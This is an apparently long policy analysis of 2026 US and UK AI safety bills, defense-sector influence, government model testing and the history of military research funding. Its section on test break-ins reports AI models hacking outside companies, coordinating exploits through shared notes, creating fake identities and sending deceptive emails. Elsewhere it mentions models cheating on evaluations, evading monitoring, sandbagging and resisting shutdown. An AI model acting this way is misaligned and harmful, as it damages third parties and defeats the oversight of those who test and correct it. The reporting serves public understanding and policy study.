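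The bill covers misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, theft of model weights, and loss of control. If a model used deception to get around its developer's monitoring and this clearly raised the danger, that would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. Developers would also have to send Commerce a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. A closed defense alliance would tend to neglect these dangers, and the bill would make the labs spend money on them.

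The commerce secretary could order a lab to suspend all or part of a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Fines would run to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke the order could spend 10 years in prison. No other official, including the president, could restrict a lab on that ground in any other way. On paper, the commerce secretary could therefore take a dangerous model away from the Pentagon. But the commerce and defense secretaries both work for the president, who would probably settle the dispute before anyone issued an order.

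This provision would not have protected Anthropic, because Hegseth used a different legal ground when he designated the company a supply chain risk. The defense secretary could use that ground again.

Another weakness is the computing threshold, which Commerce could raise but not lower. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, some of those models will fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them under it.

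### The exception for lawful government activity

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A lab would still have to assess whether its model could escape control or help someone build a weapon, even if the Pentagon was a customer. But its safety framework would not have to cover what the government might lawfully do with the model.

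Hegseth's directive requires contracts to allow any lawful use, and the FRONTIER Act would exempt lawful government use from the main civilian safety law. Together, they would leave the supplier and the civilian regulator with little say over a use that government lawyers had approved. Anyone who wanted to limit that use would have to change the law, which for the military usually means going through the Armed Services Committees.

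The exception's wording is almost identical to language California put in its own frontier AI law in 2025. Obernolte and Trahan could have copied a definition the industry already knew, without any request from defense interests. State legislators have good reason to avoid a fight over federal operations, which they have no power to regulate. Congress does have that power, so including the exception in a federal bill is a real choice, even if nobody thought hard about it.

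The bill would give Commerce one useful source of information about classified work. A lab that supplied a model under national security confidentiality could delay its public report, but it would still have to send the report to Commerce by the time it delivered the model. No civilian regulator currently has a right to that information. Developers could redact their public reports to protect national security, but they would have to explain the redactions and give Commerce the full version.

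The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, apply general consumer and privacy laws to people who use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. If the federal rules proved weak or a later president declined to enforce them, critics could not turn to state legislatures instead. The bill partly makes up for this by letting state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and sue for penalties.

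### What the Science Committee approved

Lawmakers on civilian committees found it easier to agree on bills that require little of companies. *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, from the House Science Committee's Democrats, shows that the committee took up ten AI bills at one meeting. It sent them to the House with almost no opposition, and approved the most relevant, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), by 29 votes to 0.

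This bill covers CAISI and other federal work on AI security, so it assigns work to government agencies and places no requirements on labs. Three Democrats widened it with amendments that the committee accepted by voice vote. According to House Science Committee Republicans, these added standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their answers, and a requirement that CAISI track how far AI can do AI research by itself. The last is a long-range problem that has little to do with any present military need, so a committee serving defense buyers would have no particular reason to raise it.

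Obernolte, a Republican, offered and then withdrew amendments to raise the center's authorized funding to $100 million and to let it hire enough technical experts. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, also withdrew a funding amendment, and Valerie Foushee, another Democrat, withdrew one on child safety assessments. Members often withdraw an amendment because they lack the votes or have been promised later talks, so the withdrawals aren't evidence that anyone suppressed the ideas. They do show that a danger can be left out of a bill without the Pentagon's involvement.

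The committee also approved research on labeling AI-generated content, which deals with fraud and fakes, and a voluntary national program for reporting AI flaws. Civilian committees do address everyday harms to users, which is consistent with the closed-alliance view because addressing them doesn't threaten any defense program.

| Measure | Dangers it covers | Whom it would bind | Last recorded step |
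|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA | Theft and tampering, foreign models, reliability, and a study of more advanced AI | The Pentagon and its AI suppliers | Became law in December 2025 |
| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 NDAA | Unreliable or uncontrolled weapons, nuclear launch, and surveillance in weaker terms than rival bills | The Pentagon | Awaiting action by the full Senate in mid-October 2026 |
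| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Theft, sabotage, vulnerabilities and misbehaving models | Suppliers with AI deals of $100 million or more | Proposed in October 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Weapons, cyberattack, theft and loss of control | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | In the House committees in early September 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | AI security, agents and automated AI research | Federal agencies | Approved by the Science Committee, 29–0 |

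None of these measures would do much about the concentration of power. The Senate defense text comes closest to addressing surveillance, but its wording is also the weakest. The defense committees aren't solely responsible for this gap, because the FRONTIER Act has the same gap as New York's law, which defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage.

### Subramanyam and the next Congress

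The two sets of committees are less separate than they look in the table. Subramanyam helped write the Kelly bill, which the Senate defense committee partly adopted. He is also a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act and a member of the Science Committee. In August he pressed for a September vote on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing AI systems, following an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Members like him can carry ideas from one committee to another, which is how an issue network is supposed to work.

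By the end of the year, little time was left to pass any of the 2026 bills. In mid-October Cooper and Burke were comparing the full House's defense bill with a Senate version that had only passed committee. In November Senate appropriators were still citing the committee's version in explaining their own spending bill (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*). POGO, a watchdog group that had sent Congress its own recommendations, described the NDAA as "almost done". In recent years the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees have usually settled the last differences themselves, sometimes without a formal conference, which gives them great influence over whether the surveillance language or the rules on human judgment survive.

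The Democrats' midterm victory will change who runs the House committees in January. By seniority, Adam Smith is in line for Armed Services, Frank Pallone for Energy and Commerce, and Lofgren for Science, though their party has to confirm them. Lofgren's withdrawn amendment suggests she would try to get CAISI more money. Trahan, who sits on Energy and Commerce, could become the lead sponsor of a new FRONTIER Act. In the Senate, Reed already supplied most of the defense committee's AI text while in the minority. All these people have worked on or dealt with AI safety bills for some time, so the change is more likely to affect how strict the bills are than which committees get them.

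A subgovernment is supposed to survive elections. If the fiscal 2028 NDAA under Smith treats surveillance much as the current text does, that would be modest evidence that the committees' outlook matters more than which party is in charge.

### People who move between the Pentagon and the companies

The revolving door is much better documented for traditional contractors than for AI labs. A 2021 GAO audit found that 14 large defense contractors employed in 2019 about 1,700 former senior or acquisition officials of the Pentagon. Senator Warren's office later counted 672 cases in 2022 of former government officials, military officers, members of Congress or senior congressional staff working for the top 20 contractors, most as lobbyists. This hiring shows that the companies value such people's knowledge and contacts, but neither count measures how many decisions changed as a result.

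The labs have made similar appointments. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members included former acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan and former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester. Tester had chaired the Senate subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's budget. Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works, joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

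These people may well make the labs safer, since someone who has spent years defending classified networks knows how a foreign spy might steal a model. They may also lead a company to see enemies as the main source of danger. Kwak's idea of cultural capture would cover this, but here the defense world would be influencing the industry, at the labs' invitation.

Anthropic's experience is evidence against the view that such connections protect a company. Its advisers included a former acting defense secretary and a former head of the Pentagon's budget subcommittee, yet the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk within months. Perhaps these advisers had the wrong connections for this administration. But if such advisers are useful only when the right people are in office, the alliance is less stable than the theory describes.

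Executives have also joined the military while keeping their industry jobs. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research; Shyam Sankar of Palantir; and Andrew Bosworth of Meta. The Army wanted them to advise it part-time on using commercial technology.

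A lieutenant colonel who advises the Army on adopting AI while working for a company that sells it has a conflict of interest, even if they never handle a contract. Their formal power is small, since they don't decide which AI model the Pentagon buys, but the company can learn what the Army thinks it needs, and the Army can come to see the company's way of working as normal. Good recusal rules would cover decisions about a particular contract, but they can't do much about general advice, such as whether the Army should adopt commercial models faster.

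To show that these appointments led to capture, an investigator would need to trace a change in a safety rule or a budget to one of the appointees. Counting appointments isn't enough, and the labs still have too few to compare with the older contractors' long record.

### Where the political money goes

The labs' spending on lobbying has grown quickly from a small base. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in federal lobbying in 2024, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Lockheed Martin spent more than $12 million in 2024, and Meta spent about twice that. Federal disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the amount spent on each, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the labs' spending went to defense bills and how much to civilian ones.

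Lobbyists go to the defense committees when the NDAA is nearing its final form. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to only four people, the chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services Committees. Those four have the most influence over the final text, so it would make sense to lobby them whether or not a closed alliance existed.

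Most of the large campaign money in AI has gone to contests outside the defense committees. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* notes that the network's main target for 2026 was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had written the RAISE Act. Bores was not in Congress, so he had no seat on a defense committee, and the network targeted him because the act was a state safety law.

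On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. One of the biggest labs and a leader of another were therefore paying to elect people with opposing views on regulation. The sugar growers in Cater's account, by contrast, all wanted the quota.

Where the industry spends its money suggests that it sees the civilian rules as the greater threat or opportunity. This makes sense, because a requirement to audit every frontier model would affect a lab's whole business, while a bad clause in a defense contract affects only a tiny part of it. Traditional contractors, by contrast, depend on the Pentagon and have long given heavily to members of the armed services and defense spending committees.

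Some donors, however, have a stake in both AI and defense. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI and weapons companies, and Joe Lonsdale, another backer of Leading the Future, helped found Palantir. A member of Congress elected with their support may later sit on an Armed Services committee, so money they spent on the fight over state AI laws could end up shaping the defense committees too.

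## Which dangers the government tests for

While Congress considered bills that would write CAISI's job into law, the executive branch was already choosing which dangers to test for. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their testing institutes. If a closed alliance is forming, we would expect officials to have tested since then mainly for dangers that worry military buyers and to have neglected the rest.

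### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

The British institute started in November 2023 with a very broad job. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023) from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT). In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials promised to examine risks from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

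Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that its staff focused on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They would work with the defense ministry's science laboratory and the national security community. In a letter to a parliamentary committee the same day, Kyle wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was dealing with elsewhere.

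Kyle also said the team had "always focused on" these priorities, which is hard to square with the promises of 2023. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's social effects, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute took the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that ministers were turning toward military uses of AI (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, 2025). But Kyle did not drop misalignment. He told both Parliament and the committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

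In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would lead unclassified evaluations of threats to national security and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American models with those of adversaries, look for back doors in foreign models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

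Nobody can demonstrate the worst forms of misalignment before they happen. An official who applied the word "demonstrable" strictly could therefore test whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent today, but not whether a later model might resist being shut down.

People disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop reported that the center's main role looked "more or less the same", and MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. But in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition.

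Each of them was partly right. Under its old name, the US institute had already run joint pre-release tests with the British one. In November 2024 it also set up an interagency task force on national security testing, with members from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Biden administration had therefore brought defense and intelligence officials into the work before Trump returned to office.

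Lutnick changed the center's purpose more than its tests. In March 2026, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, listed the center's five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The Commerce Department's ordinary work of promoting American business explains most of this list at least as well as Pentagon pressure does.

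The center changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, after Trump ordered the executive branch on September 29, 2026, to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still gives the same three examples of demonstrable risks.

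### How the testing works

CAISI depends on the labs' consent. Its predecessor announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and in May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements let officials evaluate models before and after release and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Testers can work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part through the task force.

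The NSA's specialists bring skills to CAISI that a civilian agency could hardly find elsewhere. They also learn what unreleased models can do, which is valuable to an agency that both breaks into foreign computers and defends American ones.

In spring 2026, CAISI's director, Collin Burns, reportedly lost the job after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and the government was in a dispute with the company at the time, so his past work there may have mattered more than any disagreement about what to test.

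*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test that the British and American institutes ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers first gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked it to write exploits, which are programs that turn a flaw into an attack. The best American models gained the highest level of control in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did not gain it in any.

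The testers then had the model attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so it was much easier to attack than a well-defended network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these steps. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability.

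Tests like these produce clear scores because the model either takes control of the machine or doesn't. But the testers told the models to attack, so the scores measure skill. A skilled model that attacks only when told to is a very different danger from one that attacks without being told.

### Mythos and the NSA

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the model has found thousands of these vulnerabilities. The White House had favored rapid innovation with few restrictions, but its officials began to discuss testing models before release.

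One proposal would have required the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models deployed by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. A city that wanted a chatbot for its tax office might then have had to wait for the military to approve the model. Economic and technology advisers worried about delays, while national security officials worried about a major cyberattack using AI. One of Axios' two sources said the proposal was already in the works before the Mythos model, so Mythos can't be the whole reason for it.

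Trump chose a narrower arrangement in his June 2, 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for advanced cyber abilities. The director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, consults other officials and then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and officials may not use the order to create a licensing system.

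Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body such as NIST. The commerce secretary advises and helps develop the benchmark. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the final text specifies that the secretary will act through the director of NIST, which an earlier draft did not. The order does not name CAISI.

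This is the clearest transfer of authority over AI testing to a defense agency. It has an innocent explanation, since the NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government. But the order gives neither the NSA nor anyone else a role in judging biological risk or misalignment.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed three similar break-ins, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In early August, Meta became the third company to report one.

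Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that two OpenAI researchers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, traced the Hugging Face incident back to early May. AI agents struggling with security tasks in a test of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

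In Meta's case, an outside testing company called Irregular set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly and gave the model, Muse Spark 1.1, access to the internet. The model then broke into another company's system and made unauthorized changes. Irregular emphasized that the model had not escaped from a sealed test environment, and said that Anthropic's incidents had involved the same kind of setup error.

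The British institute had a similar problem in its tests that July. It counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real projects. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards. Its researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved on to real targets.

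These incidents fall under both misuse for attack and misalignment. The models needed hacking skill, which official cyber tests measure, but nobody had asked them to attack outsiders. A setup error explains how a model reached the internet, but not why it attacked an outside company. Some of the models may have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise, which is less alarming than knowingly ignoring a limit. Either way, a government that tested only for skill would learn that a model could break into a company, but might not learn that it would do so without being asked.

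### Rules that only the companies have seen

By about August 1, officials had finished the framework that Trump had ordered. On August 4 they discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The officials do not plan to publish it.

Nolan's sources said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though one person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. They said companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and that during the review it stays in a high-security environment where even the lab's own employees have limited access to it.

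That last rule could burden the labs, which use unreleased models in their own work. It also covers what a company does with a model before release, which many proposals for regulating AI ignore. If the labs had dictated the framework, they would probably have left this rule out.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did have a say in it. They reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They asked that developers be free to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference, and the White House agreed. An industry request followed by a matching concession is the kind of evidence that Carpenter and Moss's standard requires. But the known concession is small. The companies sought it to protect their product development, and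 there is no sign that the Pentagon wanted it.

The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Companies that make them would avoid the burden of a review, but they fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. It would also exclude the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. A review before release would do little about those anyway, because their developers have no reason to submit them.

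Outside researchers and the public can't see the rules. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute pointed out that outsiders can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good or find out who helped shape the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, complained of a "de facto licensing regime" designed behind closed doors. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the job.

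Five Democratic senators had also asked for a public framework in a letter the day before the meeting. They wanted to know which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. The five included Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly of the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons of the Pentagon's funding subcommittee. In an iron triangle, legislators with those seats would be among the insiders. Republican chairs may have known more, but the letter suggests that the White House and the companies had left out at least some members of the defense committees.

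Officials have said little in public to defend the secrecy. Trump's order requires confidentiality for the models that companies submit, which protects trade secrets. Campus Technology gives a stronger reason, which is that a detailed hacking benchmark could help criminals evaluate and improve their own tools. A Semafor columnist wrote that the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, for both attack and defense, which any government would want to keep private.

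These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but not to hide the definition of a covered model, the names of the agencies involved or the way to appeal. The government could publish those without revealing the questions. Semafor's argument also implies that the review is partly for gathering intelligence. If so, the officials who run it have an interest in powerful cyber models beyond making them safe.

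The government can also make a voluntary review hard to refuse. In June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before letting them return. A lab that saw this would think carefully before declining a review. The episode is some evidence against a cozy alliance between government and labs, since officials delayed two of the most capable American models over a security risk. But the Pentagon had already barred Anthropic from its supply chain, which weakens that evidence.

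In the fall, Trump added a looser arrangement for the companies and a new group to coordinate the government. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29 that calls for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

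Days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) names its four leaders: the director of national intelligence, the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary who had led the talks with Anthropic. Two come from defense or intelligence, and none from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

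### What the institutes have tested

NIST's list of the center's publications and its evaluation pages include evaluations of six Chinese models or groups of models since the renaming. They cover several DeepSeek models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in 2026. At least five of the six evaluations measured cyber skill, and the Kimi K3 evaluation measured nothing else. The others also measured abilities such as software engineering, science and mathematics.

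CAISI stated exactly which areas it had evaluated for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. These areas did not include misalignment or help with biological or chemical weapons, although the center's mission covers both kinds of weapon.

The list has no comparable stand-alone evaluation of an American model since the renaming, though American models appear for comparison in the evaluations of Chinese models. In 2024, the two institutes published joint pre-release tests of American models. CAISI still tests unreleased American models under its agreements but seldom publishes the results. It may well test whether they can help people make biological weapons and keep the findings secret for good reasons. The count therefore shows how little the public can learn, and it doesn't rule out private tests for misalignment.

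The choice to test Chinese models suits the American labs, whose models usually come out ahead. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. But it also found that the Chinese model was more cost-efficient than OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Including that result suggests that the agency doesn't work only to promote the American labs.

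CAISI's closest published work to misalignment is a study of cheating. Its staff built a tool to search past evaluation records for agents that had solved a task in a way the testers hadn't intended. On 40 hacking challenges, they found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a solution online in three cases and o3 had in one. They found no such cases for the nine or so other models they checked. CAISI treated this mainly as a threat to accurate measurement. Someone studying misalignment could use the same records to investigate whether the model knew it was breaking the rules and whether it tried to hide that.

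The British institute has gone much further. In July 2025, five months after its renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, which supports outside research on keeping advanced models under control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covered cyber, chemistry and biology, as well as whether models could copy themselves to other computers or deliberately do badly in tests. In 2026 the institute has continued to run cyber tests, including on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, and the UK AISI's *AI Security Institute* describes its mission as understanding the risks of advanced AI and developing ways to reduce them.

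| Danger | CAISI's published work | UK institute | June order and August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for attack | Cyber skill in at least five of six model evaluations | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Cyber only |
| Theft of models | A stated aim, but no published test of a lab's security | Not among the priorities Kyle listed | Secure handling of models under review |
| Misalignment and loss of control | A study of cheating in tests | A research program, and tests of related abilities | No known test |
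| Unreliability in use | General benchmarks in areas such as software and mathematics | Not among the priorities Kyle listed | No known test |
| Surveillance and concentration of power | No published evaluation | Not among the priorities Kyle listed | No known test |
| Everyday harms to users | No published evaluation | Fraud and child sexual abuse, but not bias | No known test |

Britain's institute has almost everything that critics blame for the narrowing in the United States: "security" in its name, a defense laboratory as a partner and close ties to the intelligence agencies. It still studies misalignment, so a security mission can include that work if ministers want it to. Kyle told Parliament that models themselves might be dangerous, and Lutnick's statement contains nothing similar.

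Britain dropped bias from its priorities, and Lutnick attacked "censorship" in the United States. Neither change would help a military buyer much. Elected politicians and their appointees seem to have made these choices for their own reasons, so defense capture probably doesn't explain them.

### Why cyber came first

Official testing may focus mainly on cyberattacks because defense agencies wanted it to, or because cyberattacks were the first severe danger to emerge. The order of events mostly supports the second explanation. Both institutes were testing cyber skill before the 2025 changes. Trump, who had promised to keep regulation light, ordered a review less than two months after Anthropic revealed a model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities. He limited the review to cyber, although the Pentagon also has good reason to fear biological weapons. If defense agencies had chosen the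 scope based on their own concerns, they would probably have included biology.

Cyber skill is also the easiest of these dangers to measure. Testers can run a hacking challenge hundreds of times and score it automatically. A test of whether a model would help with a biological weapon may need scientists to judge the answers, and a misaligned model might detect that it is being tested and behave well as a result. An agency with few staff and 60 days to produce a benchmark would be tempted to start with cyber even without the Pentagon's involvement.

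The case for defense influence is stronger on the question of who decides. The NSA's director has the final word on which models count, under rules that outsiders can't read, and at least one source says the idea of a Pentagon testing role predates Mythos. None of this proves that anyone at the Pentagon kept misalignment off the list. But if a new danger appears, an agency whose expertise is in hacking will have a large say in whether the government notices, and officials who could act on the danger may never learn of it if the government doesn't test for it. Without intent, this would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

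The summer break-ins help distinguish between the explanations. If officials test for whatever has become a visible danger, they should now start testing whether models stay within their limits, because several did not. The August framework came too soon after the first disclosures to be a fair test. By December, NIST's list included key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring uplift, or how much a model improves what people can do. The incident guidance is a sign that the break-ins have begun to affect the center's work, but it covers how labs should respond when a model misbehaves and does not replace testing whether it will.

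## Which safety problems get funded and studied

Governments can test only for dangers that someone has learned to measure, so whoever pays for safety research now will influence what officials can test for later. Some historians think defense money redirected American science during the Cold War. If defense money is now redirecting AI safety research, the safety agenda could change without anyone blocking a bill or rewriting a contract.

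### What military money did to physics

The argument goes back to the historian Paul Forman's 1987 article "Behind Quantum Electronics", on American physics from 1940 to 1960. The historian David Kaiser (2020) reviewed its main figures in a lecture at MIT. Funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. In 1949, 96 percent of this money came from defense agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex. Congress set up the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 as a fully civilian source of grants, yet by 1954 the defense share had risen to 98 percent.

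Forman argued that this money changed the purposes and character of physics as well as its size. Physicists moved toward devices and techniques the military could use, and their later basic research often grew out of those techniques. Quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser, was Forman's main example.

Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, agreed that defense agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957. But he found that physics flourished under them, including high-energy particle physics as well as the branches most useful for weapons. He denied that the military had lured physicists away from some truer basic physics. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) later supported this, using the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics to show that the people who built military devices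 were also working on fundamental problems at the same time. Physics Today's *Cold war science* reports Benjamin Wilson's argument that plans to shoot down missiles with lasers even started a new field, nonlinear optics, which studies how very intense light behaves in materials.

Forman and Kevles can both be right, because they were partly making different comparisons. Forman compared what physicists did with what they might have done if the same money had come with other purposes, while Kevles compared it with what they could have done without the money. Similarly, a Pentagon grant for making models harder to fool is a gain for safety if the alternative is no grant, but a loss, at least for misalignment research, if the same researchers would otherwise have studied misalignment with civilian money.

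### The Mansfield Amendment and AI

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress tried to reduce the military's influence on science. Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment to the defense authorization act barred the Pentagon from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force then reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434, just under 7 percent. About half of those had fiscal 1970 money, which came to 2 percent of that year's research budget. The Navy dropped a project on preventing tooth decay after 14 years. The Air Force dropped one on whistling swans that was meant to help pilots avoid hitting them.

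The Pentagon never defined the test, so the result depended on who reviewed each project. Army field offices rejected 28 currently funded projects, and headquarters restored half of them. Air Force reviewers rejected 88 astronomy projects, and then one official reinstated 73 because the work might help with communications and surveillance.

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which paid for most AI research, did not disqualify any projects. Its managers wrote the statements of military relevance themselves, sometimes with help from the contractors. GAO doubted several of them, including one for a project to build computer tools for behavioral scientists, which was expected to cost $9.6 million. ARPA's director told the House Armed Services Committee that the agency had been steering its research toward military needs since late 1967, before the amendment.

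The same committee wanted to drop the restriction, which it called "fraught with danger" because of the harm to research, according to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970). The House voted to drop it in May 1970, but Congress eventually kept a weaker version, which required only that the defense secretary see a potential military use for the research. By opposing the rule, the defense committee defended both scientists' freedom to do general research with military money and the size of a program it oversaw.

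The amendment changed the kind of AI research ARPA funded more than the amount. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes ARPA's early support as generous and loose. MIT's Project MAC, for example, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The field's founders did not have to seek immediate applications for 10 to 15 years. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office and gave AI its own program, which exposed it to more scrutiny. The amendment then forced Roberts and his successors to justify the research by its immediate military use. The main university labs lost little money, but ARPA wanted interim reports and tangible results. After critical reviews of AI in Britain and the United States in the 1970s, ARPA also moved money from robotics to research with a defined mission.

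Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973 and doubts that the field as a whole suffered. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, his article in Communications of the ACM, reports that membership in the main AI interest group grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. He thinks ARPA's new demands fell mostly on a few elite labs, whose members later wrote the histories. The membership figures are good evidence that people kept joining the field, but they don't show what those people worked on.

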